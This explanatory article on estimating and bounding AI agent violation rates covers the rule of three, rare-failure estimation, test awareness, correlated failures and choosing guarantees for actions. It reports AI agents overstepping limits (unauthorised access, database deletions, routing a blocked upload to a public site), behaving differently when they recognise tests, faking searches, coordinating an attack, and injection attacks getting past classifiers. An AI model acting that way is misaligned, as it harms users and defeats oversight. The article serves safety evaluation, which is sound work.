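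Another of their formulas is wrong as printed. It starts with the 97% and adds back the probability that each pair of layers fails together, to avoid counting those failures twice. This adds back too much when all three layers fail together. If the layers all fail in the same 1% of runs, the formula gives a lower bound of 100% on safety, while the true figure is 99%. Such shared failures are plausible because one language model may support several layers. Bensalem and colleagues suggest using different language models, or a third layer that doesn't depend on one, but they note that different language models still share much of their training data.

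Their numbers for the care robot are illustrative, and they don't think anyone can yet estimate the real ones reliably. Each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it, so standard statistics for independent tests don't apply. Combining the layers' estimates also increases the uncertainty. If the developer replaces the underlying model, someone has to measure all the probabilities again.

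## How much evidence does a violation limit need?

To show that an agent stays within a violation limit, a developer can run it on test tasks and count the violations. Stricter limits take more tasks, and very strict limits take more than anyone can run. Some methods estimate rare violations from fewer tests, but most of them give no guarantee, and even an estimate that is accurate for the test tasks can be wrong for real use.

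### The rule of three

Suppose an agent breaks a rule with probability p in each task, and its tasks are independent. The probability that it gets through n tasks without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the developer sees no violations, a high value of p becomes implausible, because a clean run would have been unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

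(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A tolerance of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 tasks without a violation, and a tolerance of one in a million needs about three million. At 500 tasks a day, the first test takes two months and the second more than 16 years. As with the scenario approach, raising the confidence level adds far fewer tasks than lowering the tolerance. Going from 95% to 99% confidence takes about 50% more tasks.

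If the developer sees one violation, the upper bound is the value of p at which one violation or none would have had a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

The solution is about 4.7/n, so one violation raises the bound by more than half. Further violations raise it more slowly:

| Violations seen | 95% upper bound | Tasks needed for 1 in 10,000 | Tasks needed for one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
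| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 78,000 | 7.8 million |

The developer should choose the number of tasks in advance. Suppose it runs 30,000 tasks, sees one violation, and runs 17,000 more without another. According to the table, the agent has now met a limit of 1 in 10,000, but it had two chances to pass. An agent whose true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass the first test 5% of the time and the extended test another 3% of the time, so the confidence level is about 92% rather than 95%.

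An agent that meets the limit can also fail the test. If its true violation rate is half the tolerance, it has only a 22% chance of completing the 30,000 tasks without a violation. At a tenth of the tolerance, the chance is 74%. To pass reliably, an agent has to be much safer than the limit requires, or the developer has to plan a longer test that allows a few violations.

### Searching for rare failures

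A developer can make rare failures more common on purpose and then correct for having done so. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied it to harmful replies. They altered a model's internal activity to make it less safe, collected replies from the altered version, and gave each harmful reply this weight:

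weight = probability of the reply from the original model / probability from the unsafe version

The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of replies. Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version gives the same reply once in ten. A sample of 500 replies from the unsafe version should contain about 50 harmful ones, each with a weight of 1/1,000. These weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, the developer would probably see no harmful replies and could only conclude that the rate was below about 0.6%.

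On five small open models, the method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It needs access to the model's internals, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies, not on agents that take many steps. The unsafe version also has to fail in the same ways as the original. If it hardly ever shows one of the original's kinds of failure, a small sample will probably miss that kind and the estimate will be too low.

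Another approach is to reach a rare event in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) first run a model on random prompts and keep those that produce the most extreme responses. They then generate variations of these prompts, select from them in the same way, and repeat. If one prompt in ten passes each stage, four stages reach an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. They used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced extremely long responses.

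This works when failures vary by degree, as response length does. It would be harder to use for an agent that either deletes a database or doesn't, unless the developer can also measure near misses. The prompts are also artificial. Eshra and colleagues build them from random points in another model's numerical representation of words, and the estimates vary a lot depending on which model they use. They warn against reading the results as failure rates in real use.

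A third approach is to extrapolate from more common failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each of several hundred test prompts would produce a harmful reply, then used the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest in a much larger set. They found that the logarithm of the highest probability tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, if the highest probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, the exponent has shrunk by a third. The highest should then be 10⁻²·⁷, or about 0.2%, among 10,000 prompts and about 1.7% among 100,000.

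When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That accuracy is useful for deciding where to look for problems, but the true rate could easily be 1 in 10,000 when the forecast is 1 in 50,000. Their forecasts of the worst prompt were too low 34% of the time. Jones and colleagues also assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution.

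### A lower bound can only refute a safety claim

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, July 2026) presents a method that guarantees only a lower bound on the probability of harm, and only for one fixed prompt at a time.

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The possible replies therefore form a tree, and the probability of any opening is the product of the probabilities along its branch. The method works through this tree as follows:

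1. Starting from an empty reply, extend the opening that looks most likely to lead to harm, using patterns in the model's internal activity as a guide.
2. Ask a classifier whether each new opening is already harmful.
3. If it is, add its probability to a running total and stop exploring that branch. The method treats harm as irreversible, so every continuation counts as harmful too.
4. Otherwise, keep the opening as a candidate and return to step 1.

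Suppose the search finds a harmful opening of three tokens with probabilities of 1%, 2% and 50%. That opening adds 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 1 in 10,000, to the total. The total cannot be too high, because unexplored branches can only add to it. If the search is poorly guided, the bound is less useful but still true. The classifier can still be wrong, and in several of the experiments it was a short list of forbidden words.

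Nazeri and colleagues still rely on ordinary sampling for an upper bound. Their two-sided 95% interval gives an upper bound of 3.7/n, instead of 3/n, when n samples contain no violations. In one experiment, they asked a small Llama model how to make an explosive. None of the sampled replies were harmful, so the upper bound was 5.2%. With the same amount of computation, the new method gave a lower bound of about 4 in 10 million.

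The lower bound of 4 in 10 million would disprove a developer's claim that the probability of harm for this prompt was at most 1 in 10 million. It would neither prove nor disprove a claim of at most 1 in a million, since the true probability could be anywhere from 4 in 10 million to 5.2%. For another model and prompt, the lower bound was about 3 in 100 trillion and the upper bound was 28%. A low lower bound may mean that the model is safe or that the search stopped too early.

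The bound also depends on the model's settings. When Nazeri and colleagues reduced the Llama model's temperature, which controls how random its replies are, from 1.0 to 0.2, the lower bound fell from about 4 in 10 million to less than one in a quintillion. A developer who reports a model's violation rate should therefore also state the temperature.

### Violation rates measured in 2026

Some agent tests measure how often attacks succeed. Digital Applied (2026), a technology company, reports figures from Anthropic's June system card for Claude Fable 5. Attackers who adapted their methods tried to plant instructions in material that the model read while coding. They succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, in tests with 200 attempts per scenario. The unit of exposure matters here too, because if 0.41% is a rate per attempt, an attacker with 200 independent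 attempts has about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. In the card itself, Anthropic acknowledges that its Mythos 5 model sometimes still takes reckless or destructive actions.

Test conditions may also be stricter or looser than those in real use. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production. Claude Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often of the models evaluated. This result is informative about the model, but the product with its safeguards may refuse more of these requests.

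Others count violations in records of what agents have already done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

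The violation rate depends heavily on which records count as trials. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. That is 1 in 47,000, with a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 18,000 if the runs were independent. After finding a fourth incident in transcripts that the first search had missed, it searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Four in 481 million is 1 in 120 million, about 2,500 times lower than the first rate. But many of those transcripts came from other kinds of work, where the agent may have had no chance to break into anything. The rate from the narrower search is a better guide to what happens when an agent with hacking tools has internet access.

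These figures all assume that the reviewer catches every violation. If a human or AI reviewer catches only half of them, a test that finds none in n tasks gives an upper bound of 6/n on the violation rate instead of 3/n.

The February 2026 study by Rabanser and colleagues covered more models but far fewer tasks. Its 15 models were released over about 24 months. In that time, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench (the simulated customer-service desk) and hardly any on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks involving web browsing and files. Newer models handled technical faults well, such as a tool that stopped responding, but many still did worse when someone reworded the instructions.

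Their safety findings were more encouraging. The newest models broke τ-bench's rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. But the researchers used only 26 τ-bench tasks, because an earlier review had found errors in 24 of the airline section's original 50. Even with no violations in the 130 ordinary runs, five for each task, the upper bound on the violation rate would be 2.3%. If repeated runs of a task tend to have the same result, it is better to count the 26 tasks than the runs, which raises the bound to about 11%. A test this small can show that newer models violate rules less often than older ones, but it can't support a limit of 1 in 10,000.

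### Changed tasks and deliberate attackers

OpenAI has compared its pre-release estimates of misbehaviour with the actual rates after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and used the share of bad replies to predict the rate after release. Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

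The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. The model would have appeared to meet a limit of 10 per 100,000 before release, then exceeded it afterwards.

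Differences between the test software and the real product caused more of this error than changes in what users asked. Without the software differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Such differences are a particular problem for agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and outside services. Testing an unreleased agent on the real services can cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used another model to simulate the tools for OpenAI's internal coding agent. When they gave this model copies of the relevant code and records of earlier tool calls, an AI judge could no longer tell simulated runs from real ones. They warn that their results may not hold if a new model gains very different abilities.

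Small differences in wording can matter too, so an estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had an AI model reword harmful questions without trying to defeat the safety training. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability of a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 model was about one in a million. Among 25 rewordings of that question, the highest probability was 19%.

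An attacker can look for such a wording, or just repeat the same question. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. When the model gave one reply to each question, always choosing the most likely next token, 1.6% of the questions produced a harmful reply. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each question, 74% produced at least one harmful reply. A rate measured on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to the risk from someone who can ask 10,000 times, so a developer needs a separate test, and probably a separate limit, for deliberate attacks.

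### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations. It seemed to identify most of the tests from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

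In tests designed to detect misaligned behaviour, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model changes its behaviour, but an AI reviewer judged more often in these tests than in real use that this reasoning had affected the model's decisions. In simulated conversations based on real ones, the rates of all three measures of test awareness were much closer to those in real use, within a factor of 2.6. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

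The resulting error can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. A model may behave better during a test in order to appear safe. It may also take risks it would otherwise avoid if it treats nothing in the test as real, which could have contributed to the incidents at Anthropic. More testing doesn't correct either error, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in tests.

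### Failures shared by many copies

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent. Copies of one model may not be, because they share weaknesses and may influence one another. METR, which evaluates AI systems independently of their developers, describes an extreme case from July in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Counting these as 700 independent violations would be a mistake, because the agents shared information and coordinated their work.

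Dependence can also make an unsafe system look safe. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a violation on any given day. If the copies are independent, the company will see a violation about every ten days. If they all fail together, with the same chance per copy, it will see no violations for about 27 years on average and then 1,000 in one day.

In that second case, the company has about a 96% chance of a year without violations. If it counted that year as 365,000 independent trials, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1 in 122,000 per agent per day, about 12 times lower than the true rate. But the company has observed only 365 independent days, which support an upper bound of about 1 in 120.

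Grid planners have the same problem with generators, since a calculation that treats outages as independent misses the freeze that disables many at once. But planners know cold weather is a common cause and can compare outage records from cold and mild days. Generators also differ in age, design and fuel, so a freeze rarely affects them all equally. Copies of an AI model, however, can be identical, and the sentence that makes them all fail may be one nobody has thought to test.

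Bensalem and colleagues list two related problems as unsolved: calculating reliable limits from dependent records, and keeping guarantees valid as conditions of use change. Until there are better methods, a cautious developer could treat all the copies that might fail together as a single trial. If that means one trial a day, a limit of 1 in 10,000 per day would need about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a violation.

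## Which kind of guarantee suits which action?

A developer can use different guarantees for different actions an agent takes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a Claude model to classify 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. The model judged only 0.8% of them irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A worst-case guarantee would be unnecessary for most of the reversible ones, but a limit only on how often failures happen would count a wiped database the same as a misfiled support ticket.

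### What decides the choice

The more severe and permanent a loss is, the stronger the case for ruling it out instead of limiting how often it happens. The harm from a deletion, for example, depends on whether anyone can undo it. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that on November 4, 2026, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages. The professor recovered them because Dropbox had kept earlier versions where the agent couldn't reach them. When Cursor wiped PocketOS's database in April, the company lost its backups in the same nine seconds. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* explains that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, and that the cloud provider, Railway, let a single command delete both without confirmation.

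A developer can rule out a dangerous action only if they can list the conditions that might cause it, or can recognise the action whatever the conditions. With agents, recognising the action is usually easier. Nobody can list every document that might cause an agent to pay a false invoice, but software can check the amount of every payment.

A probabilistic guarantee needs an estimate of how often things go wrong. By the rule of three, 600 test tasks without an error support, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most 1 in 200. Most companies could run that many tests, but no company can run enough to estimate the rate of rare disasters.

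Failure rates estimated from ordinary use are unreliable when someone is attacking the system, and tests with simulated attacks only partly solve this. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models succeeded while an automatic check on the models' actions was switched on. But the attempts covered only 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. The attacks had also been developed against an older model, so an attacker who studies the current model may do better.

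Too much caution can also make an agent less safe. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of the actions they were asked about. In an experiment, a research vendor replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while an AI classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Still, if a company asks staff to approve every action, their approval will probably give little protection against the dangerous ones.

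### The case for deciding by the worst outcome

When nobody can estimate the probability of a disaster, a developer could use the maximin rule, which ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A gives you either $100 or a bullet, and option B gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin picks B. A might be better if you knew that the chance of getting the bullet was one in ten million, but Gardiner supposes that you don't know the odds.

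Gardiner doesn't recommend maximin for every decision. He adopts three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- There are no reliable probabilities.
- The chooser cares little about the extra gains that caution would give up.
- The riskier options have outcomes that the chooser can hardly accept.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic.

Suppose a utility is deciding whether its maintenance agent may change the settings of protective relays, the devices that disconnect equipment before it is damaged. A wrong setting could black out a city, and the utility has no data on how often the agent would make that mistake. Engineers change these settings only a few times a year and can do it in an hour. All of Gardiner's conditions hold, so the utility should not let the agent change the settings.

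Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues that whether to avoid the worst case depends on how much worse it is than the other bad outcomes and on what the chooser loses by avoiding it. In one of his examples, a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million, with unknown probabilities. A regulator following maximin would ban it. Sunstein thinks a regulator might reasonably allow it, because a $10 million loss may not matter much beside the possible gain. The sizes of the outcomes can sometimes settle a decision even when their probabilities are unknown.

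### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi thought maximin was irrational. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he imagines someone in New York who is offered a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means catching a plane, which might crash, so maximin requires the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job would be. A person who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street. Maximin would also forbid an agent to send any email, because one could conceivably ruin the company.

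Gardiner's conditions exclude the plane example, because airlines have long accident records and the better job matters a lot. Harsanyi holds that a rational person should always weigh outcomes by probability, using personal estimates where there are no records. In his view, maximin leads to sensible choices only when it roughly agrees with that calculation.

Sunstein replies that people can always produce an estimate, but it may have no basis. He notes that his two Labradors also behave as if they had estimated the risks of cars and strangers. In the relay example, suppose a blackout would cost $1 billion and letting the agent change a setting would save $10,000. If the chance of a disastrous mistake is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $100,000 and the agent shouldn't be allowed to make the change. If the chance is 1 in a million, the expected loss is $1,000 and the agent should be allowed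 to make it. A company with no evidence favoring either probability can get either answer by choosing its estimate.

The realism condition is another reply to Harsanyi. Hopster writes that scholars of precaution all seem to agree that precaution is warranted only against realistic threats. But calling a threat unrealistic is a rough judgement of probability, as Sunstein points out, so maximin can't avoid probability entirely. This weakness seems tolerable for a developer, who can treat database deletion as a realistic threat without knowing the exact rate, because agents have already deleted several databases.

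The harder problem is that precautions have costs and risks too. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", though attractive in some circumstances. A society that spends heavily to remove every potential catastrophe of unknown probability may have no money left to address a serious harm with a 90% chance of happening. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, add that real choices are rarely between a dangerous option and a safe, cheap one, because the precautions may also carry catastrophic risks. For example, if a utility forbids its agent to install software updates, attackers have longer to exploit known flaws. Disaster is then possible whether the utility allows updates or forbids them, and maximin gives little help unless one disaster is clearly worse.

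### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

One can be cautious without looking only at the worst case. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for pessimism: the probabilities may be unknown, or bad outcomes may deserve extra weight even when the probabilities are known. More testing can weaken the first reason but not the second.

*Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) develops the second. Suppose success in a legal career is worth 1 and has a 99% chance, while success in a musical career is worth 10 and has a 10% chance, and failure at either is worth nothing. The expected values are 0.99 and 1, so music is slightly better. Buchak lets a cautious person replace each probability of success with a smaller number, such as its square. Law is then worth 0.98 and music 0.1. Music would still be better if success in it were worth more than about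 98, whereas under maximin no prize would be large enough to justify extra risk.

CVaR is a severe version of the same idea, since it averages only the worst fraction ε of outcomes. A developer who minimised CVaR alone would ignore how useful the agent is on a normal day. Setting a limit on CVaR avoids this, because the developer can choose the most useful agent within that limit.

Buchak also explains why people's attitudes to risk matter less when they repeat a small gamble many times. One person might prefer a certain $4 to a coin flip for $10 or nothing, and another might prefer the flip. Over thousands of rounds, the flips are almost certain to pay close to $5 each, so nearly everyone should choose them. Small, independent errors by an agent average out in the same way, which is a good reason to limit only their frequency. Errors don't average out this way when one of them could destroy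 a company's only customer database, or when all copies of an agent fail together.

### Planning for the least favourable plausible conditions

A proposal from operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics, lies between maximin and an ordinary average. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, which first appeared in December 2025, argue that an agent needs more structure as it gets more freedom. They would choose the plan that minimises:

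the highest value of E[loss] under any distribution in D

D is a set of plausible distributions around the one the developer expects, as in the distributionally robust constraints described earlier. For example, an agent that orders stock for a warehouse would have to keep the probability of running out below a limit under every distribution of demand and delivery delays in D. The developer could instead limit the CVaR of unfilled orders.

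To apply this, a developer first defines the rules that the agent must never break and the loss it should minimise. The developer then lists the ways conditions could change, chooses how to measure those changes, and uses past periods of stress to decide how large D should be. Finally, the developer weighs caution against performance and decides what happens when a limit is exceeded. In the warehouse example, the agent would switch to a conservative ordering rule, and if the problem persisted, a person would have to authorise its orders.

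The proposal has an advantage over a single average because the developer has to state how bad conditions could get and report results for both normal and adverse ones. But Dai and colleagues describe their paper as conceptual, and they don't test an agent built this way. The results would depend heavily on the size of D, which they call a "conservatism dial". A warehouse operator can use years of sales records to set D, but there is no comparable record of the text an agent might read.

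Deliberate attacks are the biggest difficulty. Like the fraudster in the earlier invoice example, an attacker can put a normally rare but harmful sentence into every message, so putting a checker between the agent and the action would be safer than relying on the choice of D. Planning against the least favourable plausible distribution therefore suits weather, demand and equipment faults better than fraud.

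Dai and colleagues use the grid as their best example and describe its contingency rules as "minimax reasoning embedded in institutions". That describes N-1 fairly, but the industry also uses LOLE, an average, to decide how many power stations to build, and it leaves very unlikely events out of most N-1 requirements. The grid is therefore better evidence for combining guarantees than for planning against the worst case throughout.

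### An agent that maintains a utility's computers

Suppose an electricity company uses an agent to look after its servers, user accounts and support tickets. The company could sort the agent's actions like this:

| Action | Possible harm | Guarantee | How the company enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change relay settings or operate circuit breakers | Blackout or damaged equipment | Barred outright | The checker rejects the command, and the agent has no login for these devices |
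| Delete backups or give itself more access | Nobody can repair later mistakes | Barred outright | The checker rejects the command, and only a separate account has permission |
| Update software on servers | From a brief restart to days without most systems | CVaR limit | A few servers are updated first |
| Sort tickets or restart minor services | About ten minutes of staff time | Frequency limit | Staff check a random sample |

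The software updates need a CVaR limit because their damage varies so much. Suppose the company sets the limit at $5,000 per update, averaged over the worst 1% of updates, and estimates the following losses:

| Result of an update | Share of updates | Loss if all servers update together | Loss if 5% of servers update first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No problem | 98% | $0 | $0 |
| Brief restart | 1.9% | $500 | $500 |
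| Billing stops for a day | 0.09% | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Every updated server fails | 0.01% | $2,000,000 | $100,000 |

If all servers update together, the CVaR is $22,250, which is over the limit. Starting with 5% of the servers reduces it to $3,250. A limit on how often updates cause problems would not reflect this reduction, because the rate is 2% either way.

The company can't know from tests that the worst result happens in exactly 1 in 10,000 updates. If the true figure is 1 in 1,000, the CVaR is about $12,200 with the cautious schedule and $202,000 without it. The schedule makes a bad estimate much less expensive, but it doesn't guarantee that the company stays within its limit.

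For the tickets, the company could accept an error in 1 of every 200 tasks. It can test whether the agent meets this limit before deployment and keep checking afterwards, because staff can correct the errors they find.

Anthropic's coding agent already uses a similar mixture. In its automatic mode, an AI classifier blocks actions that look irreversible or destructive and lets routine ones go ahead. The classifier is also designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords to outsiders. It can only block the ones it recognises, so this isn't a worst-case guarantee. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, it missed 7% of artificial attacks even after Anthropic had improved it. For the utility's relays, withholding the login is a stronger safeguard because it doesn't depend on a classifier.

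### What changes when there is a backup

Suppose the agent could also clear old folders from a file server. Without a backup, deleting the wrong folder costs the company $50,000, so the checker blocks the agent from deleting any. If the folders are backed up, staff can restore one in two hours for $200, so the company could let the agent delete folders and limit only how often it makes a mistake.

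This works only if the backups can be restored. If 2% of attempts to restore a folder fail, the average cost of a wrong deletion is 0.98 × $200 + 0.02 × $50,000, or about $1,200, and more than four-fifths of that comes from the failed attempts. The company would probably gain more by testing its backups than by making the agent slightly more accurate. It should also keep a CVaR limit for the folders it can't restore.

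The agent must also be unable to delete the backup, and somebody has to notice the mistake in time. Tom's Hardware reported that after the PocketOS incident, Railway recovered the data and broadened its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. That delay would have helped PocketOS, which noticed immediately, but it wouldn't save a folder that nobody opens until the following month.

Even a perfect backup restores only the data. PocketOS had a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), and recovering the database couldn't undo the disruption to its customers. Nor can a backup retrieve customer records that the utility's agent has emailed to a stranger. Deleting records can therefore move to a looser category once there is a good backup, but sending them outside the company should stay barred.

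### Gaming the boundaries

Any boundary between categories gives people a reason to get around it. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Anthropic's coding agent had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Automatic mode now ignores the broadest ones, but users can still switch to another mode. A manager at the utility who is tired of waiting for approvals could be similarly tempted to call an action reversible because a backup exists, without checking that anyone has ever restored from it.

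An agent can cross a boundary without intending to cheat. At Anthropic, an agent that couldn't upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, and the classifier stopped it. The utility's agent might be unable to change relay settings but still be allowed to edit the spreadsheet that engineers copy them from. The company would have to anticipate this and protect the spreadsheet too.

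Boundaries can also be technically wrong. In September 2026 a coding agent deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, despite instructions to change only a test copy. Cross explains that the agent misjudged where the test copy ended because of a Windows feature that links one folder to another. A checker that looks only at a folder's name could make the same mistake, so it has to determine where the files are actually stored.

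### Small harms that add up

Anthropic's 0.8% figure comes from looking at each action separately, so it doesn't measure their combined effect. Suppose the utility's agent handles 2,000 tickets a day and makes errors at exactly its limit of 1 in 200. If each error costs $15 of staff time, the total is about $55,000 a year, more than the cost of the lost folder that the company worked hard to prevent. A yearly limit on total losses would address this, as a running total does for small invoices.

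Some mistakes are minor individually but serious together. Wrongly closing one ticket about a failed login looks trivial, but if the agent closes ten such tickets in a week, it may have hidden the only signs of an intruder. A yearly limit on losses wouldn't catch this in time, because the closed tickets cost nothing until the intruder does some damage. The company would need a separate rule for security tickets, such as having a person review any group of them that involves the same account.

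## How should a developer choose the tolerable probability?

The utility in the previous example could accept an error in one of every 200 tickets because each error cost about $15 of staff time. The choice is harder when a violation could destroy a database, and a probability that sounds tiny can be much too high. Suppose an agent breaks a rule once per million actions. If its customers together run ten million actions a day, the developer should expect ten violations a day, or 3,650 a year. It therefore makes sense to decide how much harm is tolerable in a year, then calculate the tolerable probability for each action.

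### From a yearly limit to a single action

Let p be the probability of a violation in one action. If actions are independent, the probability of at least one violation in n actions is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of a violation and the system takes ten million actions a day, the chance of at least one violation on a given day is 99.995%, assuming violations are independent. A day without a violation would come about once in 60 years.

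To go the other way, let q be the highest acceptable probability of any violation in a year, and n the number of actions in that year. Solving for p gives:

p = 1 − (1 − q)^(1/n)

When q is small, this is almost exactly q/n. As with joint limits, dividing is also safe when actions are not independent.

Suppose a developer accepts a 1% chance per year of a severe violation, and three kinds of harm count as severe. The developer divides the 1% among the three kinds, then divides each share by the number of actions that could cause that harm.

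| Severe harm | Share of the yearly limit | Actions a day that could cause it | Tolerance per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a customer's database and its backups | 0.2% | 20,000 deletions | 1 in 3.65 billion |
| Sending medical files to an outsider | 0.5% | 500,000 outgoing messages | 1 in 36.5 billion |
| Paying a fraudster more than $10,000 | 0.3% | 1,000 large payments | 1 in 122 million |

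Most of the agent's ten million daily actions only read data, so they can't cause any of these harms. If the developer had divided by all ten million, the tolerance for deletions would have been 500 times stricter than necessary.

No test can confirm these tolerances directly. By the rule of three, confirming a tolerance of 1 in 3.65 billion takes about 11 billion deletions without a violation, or 1,500 years at 20,000 deletions a day. More customers wouldn't shorten this, because with a fixed yearly limit, the tolerance per deletion must fall in proportion to the number of deletions per year. Confirming a yearly limit of q therefore takes about 3/q years of operation without a violation, regardless of volume.

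A separate checker makes the problem manageable. Suppose it stops all but 1 in 10,000 commands that would wipe a database. The agent can then attempt a wipe once in every 365,000 deletions and still meet the limit. About 1.1 million deletions without an attempted wipe would support that rate, and the agent makes that many in 55 days. The developer can test the checker separately by staging 30,000 forbidden commands and confirming that it stops them all. Each test gives 95% confidence, so the developer can be at least 90% confident in both results together. The calculation assumes that the checker is no more likely to miss a real attempt than a staged one, which isn't true when an attacker has studied the checker.

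### Why a fixed limit per action loosens

If the developer sets a tolerance per action and never changes it, the yearly risk rises as the business grows and the AI takes more actions. In the table, the tolerance for deletions stays at 1 in 3.65 billion.

| Deletions a day | Chance of a wiped database in a year |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.2% |
| 200,000 | 2% |
| 2 million | 18% |

At two million deletions a day, the developer could still truthfully say that its agent meets the original per-deletion limit. But to keep the yearly chance at 0.2%, the developer would have to make each deletion 100 times safer.

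Longer tasks have a similar effect. If an agent used to take 40 actions per task and now takes 400, the same limit per action allows ten times as many violations per task.

A yearly limit for each developer requires a developer to get safer as it grows, but it doesn't limit the total risk across developers. Ten small developers with a 1% limit each could together have almost a 10% chance of a severe violation in a year.

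### Limits in aviation, nuclear power and space launch

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, looked at how other industries set such limits. They use "risk threshold" for a limit on acceptable risk stated as a likelihood and severity of harm. Three of their examples show how much depends on the unit:

| Industry | Limit | Unit | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
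| US aviation | 1 in a billion | Flight-hour | Failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing |
| UK nuclear power | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | Plant-year | Death of a member of the public |
| US space launch | 1 in 10,000 | Launch | Expected casualties among the public |

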